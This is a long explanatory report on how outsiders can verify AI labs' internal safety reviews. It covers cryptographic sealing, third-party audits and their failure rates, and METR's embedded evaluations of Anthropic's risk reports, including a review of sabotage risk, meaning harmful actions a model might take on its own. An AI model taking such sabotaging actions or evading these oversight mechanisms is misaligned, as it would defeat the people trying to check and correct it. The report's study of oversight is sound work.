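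Sampling also works poorly when there are few cases. If two of the invented lab's 31 records are defective, an auditor who opens ten has a 55% chance of finding at least one, and would have to open 24 to reach 95%. For major model releases, letting the auditor open every record makes more sense.

### A visa lottery and secret court orders

Kroll and colleagues wanted a way to show that an organisation had followed its rules without making it publish the rules or the cases. They use the term "procedural regularity" to mean that the organisation applied its announced rules consistently. Their main example is the US lottery for up to 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and programming errors produced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery.

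Under the proposal, the State Department would seal its software and the applications before the draw. The random numbers would come partly from outsiders. Afterwards, the department would publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. This proof would show that the sealed software, applied to the sealed applications, produced the announced winners. Applicants could check it without learning who else had applied.

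The proof would not show that the applications were real. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an official could add fictitious entrants and give a winning place to a friend, and that ruling this out is technically difficult. They also distinguish following a procedure from having a good one. An AI lab, for example, could prove that it had followed a reckless policy exactly. Law professor Pauline Kim extended this point in a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), arguing that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code.

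The visa lottery runs on software, but an ethics committee is made up of people, so secret court orders are a closer parallel. Frankle and colleagues studied the orders that American judges issue in secret to let investigators obtain people's data from technology companies. Judges seal these orders so that suspects don't find out. Courts then often forget to unseal them, and the public can't tell how much surveillance takes place.

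In the proposed system, the judge posts a commitment to each order on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The investigators post a commitment to their request for data and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this system, the prosecutor could not have produced the required proofs, because no judge would have posted matching orders.

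Frankle and colleagues tested the main components on a single computer. Each proof was 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking the simpler kinds took milliseconds. They also tested a way for judges to calculate national totals without revealing their individual figures. AI labs could use the same technique to publish an industry-wide total of the releases their committees had refused, without any lab disclosing its own number. MIT CSAIL (2018) quoted Stephen Smith, the federal magistrate judge whose work inspired the project, as hoping court administrators would embrace this kind of oversight.

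The design relies on institutions with different interests. If investigators skip a step, the company can see it and report them to the judge. Frankle and colleagues assume that the courts will post their orders faithfully, and they concede that investigators and a company acting together could post nothing. At an AI lab, the committee, the engineers and the sales team all work for the same employer, so the lab could also post nothing. The system would be stronger if customers posted too. The customer who received Model M on Monday could timestamp her access confirmation, and the lab couldn't later dispute when she got it.

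### What could a zero-knowledge proof establish about a committee?

To use such a proof, a lab would write one of its rules as a computer program that checks a record and returns yes or no. It would then publish a proof that the program returns yes for the record behind a particular hash. If the record breaks the rule, the lab can't in practice produce a proof that passes. However, many of these proof systems need secret random numbers during setup, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Several independent institutions should therefore do the setup together, not the lab alone.

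The table applies this to the invented lab's release.

| Rule or question | What a proof could establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did all five members vote? | Five different registered members signed the vote | An assistant used a member's signing key |
| Did they read the full report first? | Each member signed a statement of having read it before signing the vote | Two members signed after reading only the summary |
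| Did the vote come before the release? | The vote has an earlier timestamp than the release order | Three customers received the model without a release order |
| Did the filter condition survive? | The release order contains the same condition as the committee's approval | The sales team switched the filter off a week later |
| Was the risk acceptable? | The members signed a conclusion that it was | The conclusion was wrong, or not their real reason |

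The first four rows concern facts that a program can check in a document. No program can reliably determine whether the committee was right to accept the risk. The lab could use an AI model to grade the committee's reasons and then prove what grade the model gave, but outsiders would still have to decide whether to trust the model's grading.

Sealing the reasons is useful even though it doesn't prove they were good. If the model later causes harm, the lab can't pass off a thoughtful memo as the careless original, because a court that obtains the memo can check it against the hash. In the dispute over GPT-4's test in India, a timestamped record of the approval would have given outsiders one of the two dates they lacked.

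A related technique could protect dissenters. Frankle and colleagues suggest that a judge could sign as a member of a group, so that readers know someone in the group signed but not who. The committee member who opposed the invented lab's release could sign her published objection this way. The public would know that one of the five reviewers had signed it, but her colleagues might still guess which one because the group is so small.

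### Why website certificates are hard to leave out of a log

Public logs of website certificates show that the method can work on a very large scale. A certificate is a file that helps a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Companies and agencies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and an authority that makes a mistake or gets hacked can issue one to someone who doesn't control the site. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs, built on Merkle trees, that lets site owners look for certificates they didn't request.

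Browsers give the authorities a strong reason to use the logs. According to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* (2018), a US government notice, from July 2018 Google's Chrome browser would trust publicly issued certificates dated after April 30 of that year only if they appeared in a log. An authority can still issue an unlogged certificate, but Chrome users who visit the site will get an error. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy also requires evidence from logs run by at least two operators, which makes it harder for one dishonest operator to hide a certificate.

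Someone still has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet directory service that Cloudflare runs. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only when outsiders alerted it around the start of September 2025 (Cloudflare, *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025). The company found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Since a large security company overlooked entries about its own service for more than a year, an AI lab's ledger would need someone assigned to watch it.

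### Proposals for AI records

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply these tools to AI, but they mostly record automated decisions, such as whether an AI agent may take a particular action. The closest to a confidential review is *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). It describes how a funding agency could prove that the approved AI model evaluated the file an applicant submitted, that it used the approved scoring rules, and that nobody changed the result. This works only if software does the evaluation, because the proof relies on a chip signing a statement about the program it ran, and there is no equivalent for a decision people make in a meeting.

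An AI agent's actions are also easier to record than a committee's, because the software can create a record every time it acts, while a committee's secretary has to decide what to write down. *AIREP* acknowledges that even an automated system with a valid signature can produce a false report, and that outside witnesses can't guarantee that it recorded every relevant event. It also lacks demonstrated outside adoption.

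For an AI lab, the most useful idea in these proposals may be to make one step depend on evidence of the previous one. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that a system could block an action until it received verifiable evidence that an earlier action had gone through the required checks. A lab could program its release system to require a sealed approval, but it could also remove that requirement, so a cloud company that hosts the model or a government that buys it would be a more credible gatekeeper.

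Such a gatekeeper would require proof that a timestamped approval was in the lab's tree before running Model M, much as Chrome does for certificates. The approval would need to include a hash of the model's files, or the lab could use the approval of a weaker version to release a stronger one. Customers could still receive early copies by another route, and no outside gatekeeper would see a model that the lab used only internally.

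## What does a third-party attestation vouch for, and how often is it wrong?

Outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the sealed record behind it describes a careful review. Somebody they trust has to open the record, compare it with other evidence and report back. A third-party attestation is one such report, in which an outside examiner signs a statement that a claim meets stated criteria. Companies have long bought attestations for their accounts and computer security, so there is plenty of evidence about how attestations go wrong.

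### What an examiner signs

Accountants call the work behind an attestation an assurance engagement. It begins with a claim by the company's managers. The invented lab's managers might claim that its safety committee approved every model before any customer could use it. The examiner gathers evidence, such as minutes, customer records and interviews, and judges the claim against criteria, here version 4 of the lab's release policy. The examiner then signs an opinion. An unqualified, or clean, opinion means the examiner found the claim correct in every respect likely to matter to a reader. An examiner who disagrees can state an exception or reject the whole claim, and one who saw too little evidence can decline to give an opinion.

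An examiner giving reasonable assurance gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is correct, though not with certainty. Limited assurance takes less work. The examiner mostly asks questions and looks for inconsistencies, then states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong. At the invented lab, an examiner giving limited assurance might read the decision log and interview the chair. An examiner giving reasonable assurance would also compare the dates of the votes with the dates when customers first used each model, and would have a much better chance of finding the three customers who had Model M on Monday.

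An attestation also vouches for more if the examiner tested the lab's controls over several months rather than on one day. A control is any step that should prevent or catch a mistake, such as a lock in the release system that keeps customers out until someone records the committee's approval. SOC 2 is a kind of security report that many technology companies buy. For a Type I report, the examiner checks whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the examiner also checks whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The invented lab's lock could pass a Type I examination on November 1, and the sales team could bypass it on November 9. Corporate Compliance Insights points out that even a Type II report confirms only that specific controls worked during a set period and does not guarantee security.

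The table shows what a clean opinion on the invented lab's review process could tell outsiders if it covered a whole year and all seven claims.

| Claim | What a clean opinion could support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The committee met throughout the year | Whether the lab will keep it next year |
| Coverage | Every model on the lab's release list went to review | Models missing from the list |
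| Timing | Votes came before releases in the cases tested | The cases nobody tested |
| Procedure | Members followed the written rules | Whether the rules were any good |
| Independence | Members declared their interests | What would have happened to a member who refused |
| Reasoning | The published reasons match those in the file | Whether the reasons were sound, or the real ones |
| Effect | Staff applied the committee's conditions | What staff changed after the year ended |

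Few opinions would cover so much, because the lab chooses which claims to have examined. It could buy an opinion on only the review's existence and procedure and still advertise an independently attested review process. Outsiders would have to read the opinion to notice how narrow it was, and companies usually show their SOC 2 reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. Those customers may also find a list of exceptions that the examiner considered too minor to affect the conclusion.

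### Proposals for AI labs

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside reviewer check whether a lab follows its own published safety framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks.

In the minimalist version of the proposed review, one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) would read documents about how the lab intends to govern itself, such as organisation charts. The lab would then announce that a review had taken place, without giving the result. Outsiders who doubted the lab's statement that it had reviewed a model would have only a second statement from the lab, that its review process had been reviewed. In the most comprehensive version, accountants and experts on the relevant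 risks would examine internal reports, interview staff and inspect technical systems every year. The lab would publish a summary and delay certain actions, such as a release, until it complied in key areas. An intermediate version would make the overall result public but keep the summary private.

No existing kind of firm is an obvious choice for this work. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four highly on compliance experience and handling sensitive information, but low on knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research knew the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviewing people. Legal privilege could protect what they find, but this might help the lab more than the public, since the lab could use it to keep a bad finding confidential.

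The reviewers would also depend on what employees told them. Homewood and colleagues cite some studies in which staff told auditors about problems they had not shared with senior managers, and others in which people kept quiet because they feared retaliation or stood to gain as a group. At the invented lab, the two committee members who read only the summary would have good reason not to admit that. Private interviews would help only a little with such a small committee.

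*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company and state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. It sets out four assurance levels, with cost estimates it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access to the lab's decisions | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Selected documents, some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
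| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, release checklists, interviews across departments | Problems in processes they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any decision, with major ones reviewed as they happen | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

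Level 2 is the lowest level at which auditors would properly test a claim like the invented lab's. In one sample conclusion, they "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which would cover timing and procedure for Model M. However, auditors at this level assume that the lab isn't actively deceiving them and that the processes they sampled are representative. They could also be right about Model M but give a misleading picture of the company if they missed a riskier internal model.

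Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. Many of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies, so they have an interest in promoting audits, but they are frank about what each level would miss.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, describes a narrower role for outside assessors. They can confirm a company's own tests, challenge its conclusions with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that it lacks. Some also examine the lab's reasoning from the test results to a decision to release. But the Forum's account does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance, and an assessor could do everything it describes without learning whether a committee voted. A lab's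 announcement that third parties assessed a model may mean only that an outside biologist helped design some of the tests.

Few companies had promised much auditing by December 2025, when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks. On internal audit (checks by an independent unit inside the company), seven companies scored 0% and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. External audit was more common. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising yearly outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for reviews about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of whether it followed its framework. The newer frameworks are fuller, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), they still sometimes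 lack genuinely independent audits.

### Facebook and Delve

In 2011, Facebook settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and agreed to outside assessments every two years. PwC assessed the period from February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook users' data without permission from 2014 to 2016. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report through a freedom of information request, puts the number of people affected at up to 87 million.

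Part of the collection took place before PwC's period began, so the assessment wasn't necessarily wrong about every control it covered. But Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, well within the period, and CBS News reported that it was unclear from the heavily redacted document whether they had told PwC. Either PwC gave a clean opinion without knowing about the company's most important privacy failure, or it knew and considered the failure compatible with effective controls, which would make its opinion much less reassuring than it sounded.

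The invented lab could get a clean opinion the same way. Its managers might know about the three early customers but not mention them, and an examiner who relied on the managers' list of releases would have no reason to look for them.

A more extreme allegation came in March 2026, when Delve, a startup that helped companies obtain security attestations, was anonymously accused of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and for certificates under ISO 27001, an information-security standard. deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company also wrote the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without doing the work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) relayed the accusation and Delve's denial. The startup accelerator Y Combinator later dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused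 of fraud* (2026), but that doesn't establish that the accusation is true. If it is, Delve's customers may have relied in good faith on audit opinions that weren't based on any examination.

### How often do inspectors find fault with auditors?

Neither case shows how common bad attestations are. The best figures come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and must by law publish a report on each inspection.

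The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed the opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. For the Big Four, the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. It was 8% in the 2025 inspections, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

| Auditors inspected in 2025 | Share of inspected audits with deficiencies |
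|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| EY | 5% |
| PwC | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |
| Auditors of brokerage firms | 66% |

The last figure comes from a separate inspection programme, which Bloomberg Tax covered in *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), and it may not use exactly the same measure. Even so, the range suggests that the choice of auditor matters a lot.

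These rates measure how often audits are deficient, not how often auditors approve false accounts. The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, but warns that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. An examiner who signed off on the invented lab without checking any customer records would have done a deficient job even if every customer had waited for the vote. An examiner may also gather plenty of evidence and still be deceived. The PCAOB chooses most audits for inspection because they look risky, as Thomson Reuters explains, so the deficiency rate for all audits may well be lower.

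George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the latest improvement is real. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the fall from 20% to 8%. EY's rate had been 37% two years earlier. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but nothing similar this time, and the four firms' reports are dated over nine weeks instead of on a single day. Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, removed some of the inspectors' findings. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's budget.

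Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The Big Four's 12% rate in 2020 also makes 8% look less extraordinary than in his account, which begins in 2022. And the PCAOB's acting chair had already reported further improvement at the largest firms in preliminary findings for 2025, though not necessarily on this scale. But outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. They don't see all of the final reports either. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG that it may publish criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months.

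### How much should a clean report change an outsider's mind?

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that the invented lab followed its review process all year. She expects an auditor to give a clean report 95% of the time when a lab has followed its process. She also needs to estimate how often the auditor gives a clean report when a lab hasn't. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI labs.

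Imagine 1,000 labs like this one. Of the 700 that followed their process, 665 get a clean report. If the auditor misses half of all failures, 150 of the other 300 labs get one too. That makes 815 clean reports, of which 665 are deserved, so the outsider should now be about 82% confident. If the auditor misses only 10% of failures, just 30 labs get an undeserved clean report, and her confidence should rise to 665 out of 695, or about 96%. With *m* for the share of failures the auditor misses, the general formula is:

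P(followed | clean report) = (0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + *m* × 0.30)

An auditor who gave everyone a clean report, as Delve's auditors allegedly did, would leave her confidence at 70%, where it started. An overly strict auditor is much less of a problem. If the auditor missed 10% of failures but also refused clean reports to a fifth of the labs that had followed their process, a clean report would still raise her confidence to about 95%.

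The PCAOB's 8% can't be used as an estimate of *m*, because it measures how often auditors gathered too little evidence, not how often they passed a company that had failed. A lab could get a better estimate by arranging for a few fictitious records in which a vote came after the release, then checking whether the auditor reported them. GAO tested review boards in a similar way, with a fictitious study. Someone outside the lab would have to hold the list of planted records, so that the lab could prove afterwards that they were fictitious.

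### Who should choose the auditor?

Auditors usually want to keep their clients. Homewood and colleagues point out that this can make them too lenient, and that the pressure may be greatest on small firms that get much of their income from one client. Auditors also benefit from a reputation for honesty, which gives them a reason to be strict. Homewood and colleagues suggest that labs avoid reviewers who also sell them consulting or model evaluations, though that would rule out some of the firms that know the models best.

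Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's record supports the idea, because its inspectors have found hundreds of weak audits that the audit firms' clients had little reason to expose. But if Kramer is right, the record also shows how a government could weaken such a body without abolishing it. The public would then have to worry about whether the lab's committee, the auditor and the auditor's inspector were independent.

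They also want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Suppose a lab can quietly try up to three auditors and publish only the first clean report. If each auditor independently misses 10% of failures, a lab that broke its rules has a 27% chance of getting a clean report. The outsider above, who was 96% sure after seeing a clean report, should then be only about 90% sure.

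A stricter rule would stop labs from choosing or paying their auditors at all. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at level 3 and independently selected teams at level 4. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe testing a similar remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't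 show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It is also easier to repeat a pollution measurement than to check how a committee conducted a meeting.

In 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica affair, the FTC issued an order that gave the agency the power to approve or remove Facebook's assessor and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said.

AI labs in the United States could face similar pressure from insurers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded the audit nonprofit AVERI, told Fortune (2026) that insurers were moving quickly and might require audits before they covered the leading AI companies. An insurer loses money if an auditor misses a serious fault, so it has more reason than the lab to choose a strict auditor. But the insurer would care mainly about faults that lead to claims, and might not mind if two committee members had read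 only a summary.

These measures don't help the public much if the lab can withhold a bad report. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference. A lab could reduce the problem by announcing the auditor, the scope and the publication date before the work begins. In the example with a 10% miss rate, suppose an outsider knows that an audit has finished and that the lab would have published a clean report. If no report appears, she can lower her estimate from 70% to about 11%. She couldn't do this if she had never heard of the audit.

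## What have evaluators inside AI labs been able to tell the public?

A lab that hires an auditor largely decides which records to hand over. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. The lab has less control over what this evaluator learns, because staff may mention things that nobody put in a file. What the public learns still depends on the contract, especially on who decides what the evaluator may publish. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025.

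### METR's first three reviews

METR started by reviewing documents. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied the unredacted report, sample test data, interviews with key employees, and a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR agreed that the risk was low.

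METR also used an "assurance checklist" to ask Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR printed the checklist in its review but could not yet publish the answers. In its follow-up questions, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions by comparing the full report with the public version. It assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had fairly weighed the public's interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified, and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred. Without this kind of confirmation, readers can see the marked redactions but can't tell whether the remaining text has also been changed.

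Much of the improvement in that report happened out of public view. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic fixed some of them. In March 2026, METR (2026) made such changes easier to follow by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. One assessed the February 11 version, and the other assessed a revised draft that METR received on March 3. An appendix explained how the two reviews differed.

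METR did the same in May 2026 and was much more critical. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. That section covers the danger that a model could do scientific work without people, and do it well enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6. METR agreed, but found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

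The main problem was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic relied mainly on their opinions because Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low.

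Five of the 16 participants had at first given a different answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. In the updated review, METR no longer counted it as an issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but still described it in full in an appendix. METR recommended that readers use the original.

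METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the months in which people had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Some of this evidence did not exist when the model came out. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the report. Opus 4.6 may have been as safe as Anthropic thought, even though the company's published case was too weak.

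METR started this review on March 6 and delivered both versions on April 27. Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information but removed nothing. It could also veto the whole review. The veto was less of a risk because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would have known a review was missing if the company had blocked it.

### The four companies that stayed

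METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, used a different process. From February 16 to March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use in the public report, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

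A company could also withdraw without the public hearing about it. Suppose six labs join such a pilot and two leave after reading unflattering private reports. The public would see an accurate report on four labs, with no sign that two had left, and the industry would look better than it is. The freedom to leave quietly may have been necessary to persuade four competitors to join a first trial. But it removes the protection that readers had in the Anthropic review, where METR could at least say that the work existed.

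METR stated that, unless the report noted otherwise, no participant had redacted additional information important to its conclusions. This helps readers judge the findings on the four companies, but it doesn't help them assess companies outside the report.

### Anthropic's "factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic published a new risk report covering its models as of July 15. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

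Anthropic was less sure in the private report it gave METR than in the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and told the public that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

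Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two and the company leaned towards a lower figure. But readers would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was about a very important number. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under Anthropic's policy, progress crosses a threshold if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

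An outsider could not have found this difference between the public and private reasoning in a decision log, and a sealed record would have shown only that nobody had altered the private version. For the public to learn of the difference, someone had to read both versions and be free to talk about them.

METR's review of the August report was part of a larger investigation, published the same day, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's description of its access, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, figures on computing power, internal forecasts and benchmark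 scores for internal models. METR therefore had test results for unreleased models, but Brinsa reports that it neither asked to try the models nor received them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This estimate describes October and measures how quickly the models improved from all causes, while Anthropic's August figure was about how much AI helped the researchers, so the estimate doesn't prove the August statement wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) lost such distinctions when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

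METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

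The evidence that remained public was the weaker half of the case. It included informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, in which employees voted with emoji and on average estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. Readers could not judge the stronger half, so those who found the case convincing were mostly trusting METR. The evaluators acknowledged that people would have to rely on their judgement "much more than would be ideal", and a UK committee has asked for the full report.

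### How a redaction summary helps

A redaction summary is an evaluator's public note on whether the lab removed material and whether the findings depend on it. The simplest kind lists what is missing. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato of METR explained that the redactions covered details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none had affected METR's conclusions. A reader could treat that evaluation as nearly complete. According to the summary of November 2026, readers should treat the assessment as an expert opinion with some of the evidence attached.

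Suppose an evaluator at the invented lab writes that she has "concerns about the timing of the release" but gives no details. Readers can't tell whether she had only a rumour or the lab deleted the three customer records that proved her point. If she can add that the lab removed evidence her finding depends on, readers know she had evidence and can press the lab to explain the deletion. The lab also has a reason to remove less, because it knows she will mention the removal. The "withheld" row in the invented decision log had a similar purpose, but the lab filled in that row itself.

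Redaction summaries don't cover material that the evaluator never saw. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's 11 weeks, although the access turned out better than METR had expected. A right to report refusals would solve this. The evaluator at the invented lab could then write that she had asked for the dates when customers first used Model M and that the lab had refused. That wouldn't reveal the dates, and the lab might have had a good reason to refuse, such as a promise of confidentiality to a customer. But the customer who received the model on Monday would learn that her invoice mattered. Without this right, the evaluator would have to leave timing out, and readers might assume she had never thought to check it.

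### Three sets of terms

On October 15, 2026, during the investigation, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The company had recently signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA, reported that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

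Anthropic gave up its veto over what this team publishes. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

These terms are stricter on Anthropic than the terms for METR's November assessment, which let the company redact any non-public information. That assessment began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The heavy redactions in November are therefore poor evidence of how the new terms will work. The first report written entirely under the new terms will be a better test, especially if Anthropic wants to redact training data that doesn't clearly fit one of the categories.

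Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. When Anthropic announces that "independent evaluators" have examined something, how much the public can learn from their work depends on which evaluators they were.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce let each organisation publish independently on an agreed subject.

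| | METR at Anthropic, spring 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's power over publication | Could veto the whole review | No veto | Can request a delay |
| What the lab may remove | Sensitive information | Material in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information |
| Other important term | METR could say that a review was under way | METR may criticise the redactions | Apollo faces limits on publishing what employees said |

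Under the limits in the last row, Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee said only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. A reasonable argument for this is that employees can be mistaken or describe a colleague's work unfairly, while a formal attestation gives the public a statement the company has to stand behind.

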